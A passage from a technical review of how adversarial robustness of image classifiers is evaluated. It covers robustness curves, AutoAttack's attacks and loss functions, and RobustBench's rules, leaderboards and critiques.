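However, 0.15 is about 38/255, almost five times the usual budget. It is also four times the median change BIM needs to fool TRADES, so the attack has succeeded on most images well before 0.15. Carlini and colleagues note that ℓ∞ noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. Risse and colleagues found that, among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the closest pair from different classes differed by 0.27. The image halfway between those two is 0.135 from each, so at ε = 0.15 an attacker could turn either one into it, and no classifier can give it both labels. Most pairs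 are further apart, but the assumption that the attacker leaves the true label unchanged is starting to fail. Someone choosing between TRADES and PGD-AT for ordinary budgets can ignore this reversal.

Risse and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing published CIFAR-10 models at commonly used budgets. The table gives accuracy under PGD, converted from their error rates.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
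|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Provable robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255 and last at 8/255, where all four models do badly. The models were small, with only two convolution layers, and the training budget for the third was just 2/255. The table shows that rankings can reverse within the normal range, but stronger models trained for 8/255 might behave differently.

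In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked 30 robust models at ten budgets under each norm. As the budget changed, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two under ℓ∞. They take this as evidence against leaderboards such as RobustBench that rank models at one fixed budget.

Their results are less dramatic than they first appear. The ℓ2 ranking includes models trained against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ0 attacks (ℓ0 counts how many pixels change), and these models probably lose accuracy at different rates. Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of models that changed order beyond the standard budget, so most of the movement must come at smaller budgets, where accuracy on clean images has more influence on the ranking. For modern ℓ∞ models, the order at the standard budget seems to stay mostly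 the same at larger ones, so the TRADES and PGD-AT reversal looks like an exception.

The choice of norm mattered more. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under ℓ∞ had been trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and it ranked in the bottom half under each of the other three norms.

### Very large budgets as a check on the attack

Budgets too large for a meaningful comparison of models are still useful for testing the attack. At an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.5, every image can be turned into the same flat grey. A deterministic classifier gives that grey image one label, which is correct for only 10% of a test set with ten equally common classes. If accuracy at this budget is well above 10%, the attack has failed to find adversarial examples that must exist.

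Tramèr and colleagues used this check on a defense based on error-correcting codes, one of the thirteen they broke. The defense assigns each class a string of zeros and ones and trains a separate network to predict each digit. It then picks the class whose string best matches the outputs, so a few wrong digits may not change the answer. The paper that introduced the defense included a curve with nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, and presented the quick drop in accuracy as ε grew as evidence of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues concluded the opposite from the same curve, because 40% is far too high at that budget.

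They found a numerically unstable chain of functions in the code between the networks' outputs and the attacker's loss. Removing it and using a better-behaved loss lowered accuracy at ε = 0.031 from the reported 57% to below 20%. Accuracy fell below 5% when they then targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, restarted each attempt five times, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at any step.

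The Tsinghua white-box curves pass this test, since iterated attacks reduce the accuracy of all eight CIFAR-10 models to zero as the budget grows. One black-box result, for NES against RSE, fails it. At a budget of 0.293, the median change NES needed to fool RSE, the model still classified about half the test images correctly, although most of them would be unrecognisable. This is another sign that NES was failing against RSE's noise.

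Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because even a poor attack can look adequate when the budget is so large that almost any change fools the model. ADP's accuracy also reaches zero at large budgets under BIM, yet NATTACK showed that BIM had overstated ADP's accuracy at 8/255.

### Accuracy against attack strength

The second kind of curve needs a fixed budget, which is harder to set for ℓ2 attacks on ImageNet because the models take images of different sizes. Dong and colleagues therefore divided the ℓ2 length of the change by the square root of the number of values in the image. They set the budget to √0.001 on this scale, which is a typical change of about eight steps out of 255 per value.

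Dong and colleagues give the example of an attack that reduces one defense to zero accuracy after 10 iterations and another after 100. They call the second more resistant to that attack. How much this matters depends on how easily the attacker can keep going. Queries to someone else's system cost money and may attract attention, so a model that withstands 20,000 of them has some protection. A white-box attacker runs the model on their own computer, and Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which such an attacker could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

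For white-box attacks, the curve is more useful for checking whether the attack has run long enough. Carlini and colleagues advise running the attack until the curve flattens, then checking that doubling the iterations doesn't strengthen it. They estimate that this usually takes up to 100 iterations on CIFAR-10 and up to 1,000 on ImageNet at a budget of 8/255. For these curves, Dong and colleagues ran C&W for only up to 40 iterations on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet.

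ADP again shows that a short attack can overestimate robustness. Its original evaluation used 10 iterations and reported 48.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, which cut accuracy to 26%. Accuracy then fell to 20% with 50 iterations and 10% with 250. Further iterations made no difference, but three runs from different random starting points lowered accuracy to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a heavily distorted image and works back towards the original along the class boundary, eventually reduced it to zero. A flat curve therefore shows that one attack has stopped improving, but another may still succeed.

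Results from short attacks can be a poor guide even to which models will fail under longer ones. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) compares 10-step and 200-step PGD on a set of encoders, which are networks that turn an input into a list of numbers. Under the longer attack, 17 of them lost at least 20 percentage points. The share of inputs that survived the short attack had essentially no correlation (−0.006) with the size of the drop. A measure of drift was a much better guide, and the 11 encoders with the most drift were all among the 17.

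### The limits of curves

Each point on a budget curve is only as reliable as the attack used to compute it. Dong and colleagues plotted each attack separately, which shows how the attacks differ but leaves readers to combine them. Carlini and colleagues had recommended taking the most successful attack for each image. On a budget curve, this means using the smallest d that any attack found for that image. The combined curve can lie below every separate one, because different attacks may succeed on different images.

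Scionis and colleagues compute a full curve with groups of minimum-norm attacks. They allow up to 12,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image and choose how to divide these among the attacks. On 13 models not used for tuning, the robust accuracy they measured at the standard ℓ2 budget was at least as low as AutoAttack's, and 1.5 points lower on average. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points. Computing a full curve therefore need not make the test much weaker at the standard budget. However, all the attacks use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't faithfully evaluate defenses that mask gradients.

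The other obstacle is the amount of computation required, which Risse and colleagues name as a main limitation. AutoAttack needed between 192 and 6,691 passes per image on the same 13 models under ℓ∞. Scionis and colleagues reduce the computation by stopping some tests early. More passes can only lower a curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 passes already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, there is no need to finish testing the new one.

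Curves that cross also don't yield a ranking. One way to get one is to measure the area under each accuracy curve, which equals the average across images of the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds. In the ten-image example, the area is 9.0 for A and 11.1 for B. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that this area depends on the model's accuracy with no attack, so it isn't a fair comparison between models that differ in that accuracy.

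Scionis and colleagues instead compare each model with an imaginary one that matches the best real model on every image. If the two lists in the example give the ten images in the same order, the imaginary model's average is 12.6, so A scores 71% and B 88%. These scores depend on which models are in the comparison, and adding a strong new one can lower every other model's score. They also give robustness at large budgets as much weight as robustness at small ones. B scores clearly higher, even though A is the better choice if attackers can't exceed 8/255. Scionis and colleagues recognise this problem with areas and advise users to consider which part of the curve matters for their application.

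## How do AutoAttack and RobustBench evaluate a model?

AutoAttack tests a model at a single perturbation budget and uses all its computation to find as many adversarial examples as it can at that budget. Croce and Hein designed it at the University of Tübingen and described it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). They did so because even researchers who tried to follow Carlini and colleagues' guidelines sometimes published robust accuracies that were too high. Croce and Hein attributed this to the lack of a test that works without tuning for each new defense. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, and the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank models.

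### APGD and its automatic step size

The first two attacks are versions of PGD. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and a bad choice can make a weak model look robust. Croce and Hein also found that the loss usually stops rising after a few iterations, so a longer run adds little. Their version, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size during the run. APGD's only free parameter is the number of iterations, which AutoAttack sets to 100.

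APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, enough to take a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other. Each move combines three quarters of the new step with one quarter of the previous move. In a run of 100 iterations, there are checkpoints after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
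- The highest loss so far has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size did not change there either.

After halving the step size, APGD returns to the image with the highest loss so far. The early iterations therefore search the whole permitted region, and the later ones search near the best image found.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six fixed versions of PGD on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With cross-entropy, the usual loss function, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was small, with average accuracy at 54.84% under the version of PGD that most often did best and 54.00% under APGD. Switching APGD to the DLR loss, described below, made more difference, lowering average accuracy to 48.53%.

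### Why rescaling defeats cross-entropy

A classifier gives each class a raw score z, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest score. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, p_y. Its gradient with respect to the pixels is

∇ₓ CE = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓ z_y + Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ ∇ₓ zᵢ

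If the model gives the true class a probability p_y close to 1, every other probability is close to 0. All the coefficients in the formula are then close to 0, so the gradient vanishes.

Suppose a model with four classes gives an image the scores 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. Multiplying all the model's scores by 1,000 keeps the classes in the same order for every image, so the new model makes the same decisions and is just as robust.

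| Scores | Probability of true class | Coefficients in the cross-entropy gradient | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 64% | −0.36, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03 | −0.5 |
| 3000, 2000, 1000, 0 | 100% | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.5 |

In the second row, the runner-up's probability is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which standard computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then also zero, so PGD has no direction in which to change the input, and the model appears robust.

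The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss avoids this problem:

DLR = − (z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z_π₁ − z_π₃)

Here π₁ and π₃ are the classes with the highest and third-highest scores. The loss is −(3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = −0.5 for the original scores and −1000/2000 = −0.5 for the larger ones. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive factor, or adding the same constant to them, doesn't change the loss. The loss stays between −1 and 0 while the model's prediction is correct and becomes positive when it is wrong. If an attack changed the scores to 2.4, 2.6, 1 and 0, the loss would rise to 0.2/1.6 = 0.125.

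This problem occurs in published models, such as a CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues released in 2019, whose cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. The model classifies 81.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 79.7% under APGD with cross-entropy, but only 41.2% under APGD with the targeted DLR loss. Dividing the model's scores by a constant was enough to make PGD with cross-entropy much more effective.

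AutoAttack uses cross-entropy for the first attack and a targeted version of DLR for the second. For a wrong class t, the targeted loss is

Targeted DLR = − (z_y − z_t) / (z_π₁ − (z_π₃ + z_π₄)/2)

The denominator has to change because, in the example, an attack aimed at the third-ranked class would otherwise have a loss of −(3 − 1)/(3 − 1) = −1. The loss would stay at −1 until the ranking changed, so the attack would again have no gradient to follow.

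The second attack targets each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image, in a separate run for each. This covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. Any wrong label counts as a success, even if it isn't the targeted one. In 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet, the targeted version reduced accuracy further than the untargeted one, sometimes by more than 12 points.

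### FAB and Square Attack

The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), searches for the smallest change that fools the model and succeeds if that change is within ε. At each step, it approximates the boundary between two classes as flat to find a nearby point on the other side. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every class's score at each step, which is impractical with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. AutoAttack therefore uses a targeted version that involves only the true class and one wrong class at a time, again for nine wrong classes. FAB uses the gradients of the raw scores, so very large scores don't stop it as they do attacks based on cross-entropy. It reduced the accuracy of Atzmon and colleagues' model to 40.7%.

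Square Attack, the fourth attack in AutoAttack, is a score-based black-box attack that uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random positions and keeps a change if it brings the model closer to a mistake. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image and includes it mainly to test defenses that mask their gradients, since these could defeat the other three attacks.

### The worst case for each image

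An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. To save time, each attack runs only on images that the earlier ones have not broken. RobustBench's documentation, by Croce and colleagues, gives an example with 50 CIFAR-10 images and just two of the attacks. The model classifies 46 images correctly. APGD with cross-entropy breaks 19 of these, and APGD with DLR breaks one of the remaining 27, so measured robust accuracy is 26 out of 50, or 52%. With ordinary PGD, it was 58%. An image that survives the full AutoAttack has gone through a total of 1,900 iterations across the three white-box attacks, as well as the 5,000 queries.

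The table shows how the parts contribute on five CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at budgets of 8/255 or 0.031. It includes a 2019 model by Wang and Zhang and a 2020 model by Xiao and colleagues. The Xiao network keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. All figures are percentages.

| Model | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
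|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 55.3 | 53.1 | 53.5 | 59.4 | 53.1 | 56.4 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.8 | 59.1 | 33.6 | 31.2 | 64.2 | 29.4 | 58.6 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

On Wang and Zhang's model, the four attacks together reduce accuracy to almost two points below what FAB, the best single attack, achieves, because different attacks succeed on different images. On Xiao and colleagues' model, FAB doesn't lower accuracy at all, while Square Attack lowers it to 20.4%. Averaging accuracy over the four attacks would give 43%, more than double the worst-case figure, which shows how misleading DEEPSEC's averages could be.

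### The 2020 test

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent conference papers, 43 trained for ℓ∞ robustness and six for ℓ2. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight. For the one exception, it was 0.03 points higher than the original figure, which came from an attack that restarted PGD 180 times and needed much more computation.

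APGD with targeted DLR alone beat the published figure on 45 of the 49 models, compared with 39 for FAB, 21 for APGD with cross-entropy and 17 for Square Attack. Targeted DLR was also never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any model, whereas APGD with cross-entropy was once 89 points behind. Square Attack was most useful on handwritten digits, where it beat the published figure for all nine models.

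Croce and Hein had to change the procedure for randomized defenses. They averaged 20 gradient computations at each APGD step, and in Square Attack they evaluated each change by its average effect over 20 runs of the model. They left out FAB because it stops at the class boundary, where a little randomness can undo the effect of the adversarial change. In nine tests of such defenses, measured accuracy was always lower than the published figure, by more than 10 points in seven of them. One model's accuracy fell from a reported 47.6% to 9.9%.

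These results are strong evidence that published evaluations were poor, but they can't show how close AutoAttack's estimates are to the true robust accuracy. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the ultimate attack.

### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench is the leaderboard that Croce, Maksym Andriushchenko and others built around AutoAttack later in 2020. Each of its adversarial rankings has a fixed perturbation budget. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and the ℓ2 budget is 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues took these values from earlier research. Separate rankings cover ordinary image damage such as fog.

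AutoAttack doesn't work equally well on every kind of model, so RobustBench restricts what researchers can submit. Croce and colleagues criticised the Tsinghua benchmark for having no such restrictions. RobustBench excludes models whose gradients with respect to the pixels are generally zero, such as models that round pixel values. Attacking these requires either gradient-free methods, which tend to be weaker, or a hand-made substitute for the missing gradient, which is hard to standardise. Croce and colleagues knew of no competitive defense that relied on zero gradients alone.

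Randomized models are also ineligible, which would rule out RSE and several other defenses in the Tsinghua benchmark. Attacks that average over repeated runs often work against these models, but Tramèr and colleagues showed that this can fail. Robustness is also harder to define for them, because the same image may get the right label on one run and a wrong one on the next. Croce and colleagues accept that randomness can improve robustness, and some robustness certificates depend on it.

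The last exclusion covers models that run an optimisation loop on each image at inference, for example to search for a similar image without the attacker's change. A gradient-based attack on such a model would have to compute gradients through every step of the loop, which is very difficult or takes an extremely large amount of computation. Researchers usually need to design a loss function specifically for attacking each of these defenses.

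Croce and colleagues recognised that these rules could bias the leaderboard, but they thought reliable figures were more important than making every defense eligible. They promised to lift the restrictions once reliable standard tests existed for the excluded models. All three restrictions were still in force in the 2025 version of the documentation.

Anyone submitting a model must also provide a public paper and the trained weights, so that the maintainers can run AutoAttack themselves. With permission, they add the model to the "model zoo", a library from which other researchers can load it with two lines of code. In 2021 it held over 80 models. Researchers had been testing new attacks mainly on PGD-AT and TRADES, and the top two attacks in one public ranking for PGD-AT differed by only 0.03 points. The zoo lets them test on many more models. Croce and colleagues used it to study transfer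 and found, as the Tsinghua group had, that adversarial examples made on robust models rarely fool ordinary ones.

### Warnings and outside evaluations

Croce and colleagues see AutoAttack as a baseline that others can improve on. If an outside evaluation gives a lower accuracy, the leaderboard lists it in a separate column as the best known robust accuracy. The corrections for the top models of 2021 were tiny, with the leader's score falling from 66.58% to 66.56%.

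Square Attack lowered the accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' model by more than 10 points after the white-box attacks had finished, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, which cut accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

Because of this experience, they added a check to AutoAttack that displays a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the white-box attacks reached. The warning means that the model may need an adaptive attack, but it does not change the score. Other checks test for violations of the three restrictions. In 2021, Xiao and colleagues' model was the only one on the leaderboard with a warning.

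### The leaderboards in 2026

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 robust models on RobustBench's adversarial leaderboards in July 2026, of which 98 were in the main CIFAR-10 ranking. These are the leaders in the model zoo's own list, in a copy from August 2025:

| Dataset and budget | Leading model | No attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
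| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | MIMIR Swin-L (2023) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The best CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's 2020 test had 59.53% robust accuracy, so the record rose by about 14 points in four years. On ImageNet, the second-place model is a Swin-L from the Tsinghua group's ARES-Bench study, at 59.56%. If RobustBench used 5,000 ImageNet images, as in its documentation's example, this model trails the top one by six images.

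The order at the top of the CIFAR-10 ranking depends on which score one uses. Bunzel names a different model as the most robust, a WideResNet modified with MeanSparse, which had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. The model zoo lists it second, with 73.10%. The list gives no reason for the difference, but for several older models it gives the best known accuracy instead of the AutoAttack score, so a stronger outside attack probably lowered the figure. Researchers apply MeanSparse to trained models, and the list also includes several of the unmodified originals, each of which ranks above its MeanSparse version.

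Few researchers seem to have added models recently. No CIFAR-10 entry in Bunzel's count is later than 2024. When Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, checked RobustBench's code in August 2025, the last change was from 31 March. The release of 11 April 2025 was still the latest on PyPI, the main download site for Python software, a year later. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reported that one model ranked sixth on ImageNet, the same as in the 2025 list. AutoAttack has changed even less. By 2025, nobody had changed its code for about two years, according to RepositoryStats' *fra31 / auto-attack* page.

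Croce and colleagues said they would replace AutoAttack if another attack consistently beat it with similar compute and no tuning. They had not done so by September 2026, when *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* still described AutoAttack as RobustBench's standard tool.

Researchers have instead adapted how they use AutoAttack. Some test at several perturbation budgets. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports results at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) also uses several budgets. The results form a coarse robustness curve, and each point comes from a stronger attack than the Tsinghua group had in 2020. Others shorten the test to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* leaves out FAB, reduces the iterations from 100 to 40 and uses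 a quarter of the test images. This makes its accuracies about half a point higher than the leaderboard's, so the two are not directly comparable.

*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) surveys stronger and broader tests. The Margin Decomposition attack did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defenses. It targets models on which one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than the rest, which pulls the attack in a poor direction. MultiRobustBench extends the leaderboard idea to nine types of attack, including colour shifts and JPEG-based changes, at 20 strengths each. It ranks models by their average and worst-case performance. Talluri notes that in the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing.

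Talluri's own software computes a quick robustness score without running an attack, by measuring how well a model separates the classes internally. In his tests, its rankings had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81 with AutoAttack's, so the two methods ranked about nine in ten pairs of models in the same order. He uses the score to screen models before running the full set of attacks.

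## Where do the two approaches disagree, and which criticisms hold?

The Tsinghua benchmark and the AutoAttack paper both evaluate PGD-AT and TRADES, so their results can be compared directly. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each model classified correctly.

| Test | PGD-AT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, Tsinghua | 87.3 | 84.9 |
| No attack, Croce and Hein | 87.14 | 84.92 |
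| Under attack, as the model's inventors reported | 47.04 | 56.43 |
| White-box BIM, Tsinghua | 48.3 | 56.8 |
| NATTACK, Tsinghua | 48.6 | 55.8 |
| APGD with cross-entropy, Croce and Hein | 44.75 | 55.28 |
| Full AutoAttack, Croce and Hein | 44.04 | 53.08 |

Dong and colleagues used publicly released weights for a Wide ResNet-34-10, as did Croce and Hein. Their accuracies with no attack agree after rounding for TRADES but differ by about 16 images in 10,000 for PGD-AT. The two groups may have prepared the images differently or loaded different releases of the weights, which makes the PGD-AT comparison slightly less reliable.

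The budgets for TRADES also differ slightly. Dong and colleagues used 8/255, or 0.0314, while Croce and Hein used 0.031. A larger budget helps the attacker, so this difference should make the Tsinghua figure lower, but it is higher. BIM left 56.8% accuracy at 0.0314 and 50% at 0.037, the median change it needed. At that rate, the difference in budgets changes accuracy by about half a percentage point.

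Both groups rank TRADES above PGD-AT, by 8.5 points in the Tsinghua results and 9.0 under AutoAttack, but AutoAttack gives each model a robust accuracy around four points lower. The Tsinghua results use BIM, which, like APGD, the first of AutoAttack's four attacks, works by raising the cross-entropy loss. BIM takes 20 steps of fixed size, while APGD takes 100 steps of varying size. Switching from BIM to APGD accounts for about 3.5 of the 4.3 points lost on PGD-AT. On TRADES it accounts for only 1.5 of the 3.7 points, and AutoAttack's other three attacks account for the rest.

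### RobustBench's criticisms of the Tsinghua benchmark

Croce and colleagues criticise the Tsinghua benchmark in three sentences of their RobustBench paper. They write that it covers few defenses, leaves out some of the best defenses and attacks, sometimes gives higher robustness than the original papers did, and accepts any kind of model.

They understate the benchmark's breadth by counting only five CIFAR-10 defenses, three for ℓ∞ and two for ℓ2. The count leaves out JPEG and ADP, which have no specific threat model, and all seven defended ImageNet models.

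Their complaint about missing defenses is partly unfair. Two of the four defenses they cite, by Gowal and colleagues and by Rebuffi and colleagues, appeared after the Tsinghua paper, in October 2020 and March 2021. But a 2019 model by Carmon and colleagues, which came out at about the same time as the Tsinghua preprint, has 59.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, over six points more than TRADES. Including it would have raised the best score without changing the finding that adversarial training works best, because it also uses a form of adversarial training, with extra data.

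The missing attacks matter more. Croce and colleagues name FAB and MultiTargeted, a version of PGD that targets a different wrong class on each restart. In Croce and Hein's tests, FAB alone lowered the robust accuracy of PGD-AT to 44.75% and of TRADES to 53.45%. Adding FAB would have removed most of the difference between the two sets of results.

The critics are also right that some Tsinghua figures are higher than those the defenses' inventors reported. Under the BIM attack, PGD-AT kept 1.3 points more accuracy than its inventors had reported, and TRADES kept 0.4 points more. The differences are small, but an independent test can't expose an inflated claim if it is weaker than the inventors' own. Another attack, NATTACK, did bring TRADES below its reported figure.

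The remaining criticism is about which models a benchmark should accept. RobustBench's rules would exclude six of the 14 defended models in the Tsinghua study, three because they are random (RSE, R&P and RandMix) and three because rounding blocks their gradients (Bit-Red and the two JPEG defenses). Dong and colleagues included such defenses on purpose and attacked them by approximating missing gradients and averaging random ones.

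That repair worked for JPEG on CIFAR-10, where white-box BIM reduced accuracy to 3.2%, close to the 0.0% under NATTACK. It did not work for RSE, which kept 23.5% accuracy under BIM, although Li and colleagues had already fooled it on every image with a longer run of NATTACK. Croce and colleagues excluded these models because no standard repair is reliable for all of them, and the RSE result supports that reason. Still, the Tsinghua table shows clearly that JPEG compression does not stop a white-box attacker, a question RobustBench leaves unanswered.

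Which policy is better depends on the purpose. A leaderboard accepts models from strangers and ranks them by one number, so a single defense that defeats the standard attacks can take first place. In a one-off study, the researchers can examine each odd result. Dong and colleagues could have examined the randomized defenses more closely, since they listed those defenses' apparent resistance to query-based attacks among their main findings.

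### Does testing many kinds of attacker help?

RobustBench uses only a white-box threat model, whereas Dong and colleagues also ran transfer-based, score-based and decision-based attacks as separate tests. The preprint's appendix has about 70 more figures of curves.

Gradient masking can stop a particular white-box attack without stopping a black-box one, even though white-box testing should be enough in principle. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) therefore argue in *Beware the Black-Box* for testing defenses with both kinds of attack.

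Mahmood and colleagues also identify an attacker missing from the Tsinghua study, one who has some or all of the training data and can query the defended model. This attacker discards the original labels, uses the defended model to relabel the images, and trains a substitute on the new labels. Because the substitute imitates the defense, adversarial examples made on it should transfer better. Dong and colleagues' transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 used TRADES or PGD-AT as the substitute, and neither had been trained to imitate the model under attack.

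Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defenses against this attacker and a simpler one that can't query the model. Seven improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended network. Of the nine defenses, only ADP was also in the Tsinghua benchmark, so the study provides little direct evidence about the other Tsinghua results. But it suggests that the high accuracies in the benchmark's transfer column would fall against a better-informed attacker.

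There is other evidence that white-box and black-box tests can't replace each other. *RoBIC* (Maho, Bonnet and colleagues, 2021) measured 16 ImageNet models with one attack of each kind. Models that did well against one tended to do badly against the other, with exceptions such as an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that did best against both.

Maho and colleagues criticise the Tsinghua software for being slow and using old attacks. They timed their own test at 43 seconds per ImageNet image and RobustBench's at 48 seconds, but for ARES they wrote only "too long". The complaint about speed is fair, since ARES runs 15 attacks and many of them search over budgets. They are also right about the Boundary attack, which took on the order of a million queries per image in its inventors' tests, while some newer decision-based attacks need fewer than a thousand. But they are wrong that existing benchmarks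 work only on small images, since Dong and colleagues tested eight ImageNet models on 1,000 images.

Maho and colleagues object to RobustBench for a different reason. Its score depends on an arbitrary budget and on the model's accuracy with no attack. They propose to replace it with the half-distortion, the size of change that cuts a model's initial accuracy in half. They found that accuracy under attack closely follows an exponential curve:

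η(D) = η(0) · e^(−λD),  so  D½ = ln 2 / λ

Here D is the size of the change, η(D) is the remaining accuracy, and λ is the rate of decline. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 has a white-box half-distortion of 2.56 colour steps per value, compared with 0.10 for an ordinary ResNet-50.

This summary is neat, but it excludes by assumption much of what the curves are meant to show, because two different exponential curves can cross at most once. Exponentials fitted to the Tsinghua figures for PGD-AT and TRADES at budgets of zero and 8/255 cross at about 1/255, and TRADES stays ahead at every larger budget. Dong and colleagues found that PGD-AT was ahead again at 0.15, which these exponentials rule out. Maho and colleagues checked the exponential shape for ℓ2 changes on ImageNet, so it may not hold for ℓ∞ changes on CIFAR-10.

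### ADP and the warning signs in the Tsinghua table

ADP, one of the Tsinghua group's own defenses, shows how much a result can depend on the attack. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.0% under FGSM, 28.7% under DeepFool, 12.2% under BIM and 2.4% under NATTACK. If FGSM had been the only attack tested, ADP would have tied with PGD-AT.

On ADP and JPEG, the black-box attack NATTACK beat white-box BIM, and even the weaker black-box methods NES and SPSA did at least marginally better than BIM, so BIM was not working properly on these two models. A rule like RobustBench's automatic warning would very likely have flagged both models.

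The Tsinghua group's five white-box attacks were less varied than one might expect of five. Under the ℓ∞ norm, neither FGSM nor MIM beat BIM on any of the eight CIFAR-10 models. DeepFool beat BIM on two, by 1.4 points on Convex and 0.1 on JPEG, and the group ran C&W only under the ℓ2 norm. Tramèr and colleagues had made the same complaint about ADP's original evaluation, which used BIM, PGD and MIM. These attacks are so alike that when one fails, the others probably fail too.

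Tramèr and colleagues noticed two other odd results in that evaluation. ADP seemed more robust than a leading adversarially trained model, with 30.4% accuracy compared with 27.8% at a budget of 0.02, and the paper's main text didn't comment on this. BIM also tended to beat PGD, although the two attacks differ only in their starting points. Both results suggested that the attacks had stopped too early.

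The attack in the original evaluation took ten steps of ε/10, so a pixel value could reach the edge of its permitted range only if all ten steps moved it in the same direction. The attack could not make up for a step in the wrong direction. Tripling the step size made this possible, which is probably why this change alone nearly halved ADP's accuracy. Dong and colleagues' BIM took 20 steps of 0.15ε, a total of three times the budget, which helps explain why they got much lower figures than ADP's inventors had.

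Tramèr and colleagues eventually reduced ADP's accuracy under attack to zero. They found no sign that its design masks gradients, so ADP had appeared robust mostly because earlier attacks hadn't run long enough.

AutoAttack also broke ADP, without being designed for it. Croce and Hein found 0.00% accuracy for ADP at 0.02, and 1.02% for a version that also had adversarial training. But Square Attack, their only black-box attack, left the plain version with 88.55% accuracy when used alone, while NATTACK broke ADP almost completely in the Tsinghua test. The budgets and query limits differed (NATTACK had four times as many queries), but the result from one black-box attack still can't stand for all of them.

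### Is AutoAttack's budget unrealistic?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that the usual budget of 8/255 is so large that a simple detector can spot the altered images. Their detector uses a Fourier transform to break an image into patterns of different frequencies, then a standard classifier to look for traces of an attack. They multiply the attack's success rate by the share of its images that the detector misses to estimate how often an attacker would succeed unnoticed.

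In one of the CIFAR-10 tests, AutoAttack fooled the network on every image, but the detector caught every one, so AutoAttack's final score was zero. DeepFool also fooled the network every time, but the detector missed 53% of its images. The detector missed 43% of C&W's images. AutoAttack was easier to detect at higher resolution. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 pixels across, the detector missed 11% of AutoAttack's images, compared with 4% at 64 pixels.

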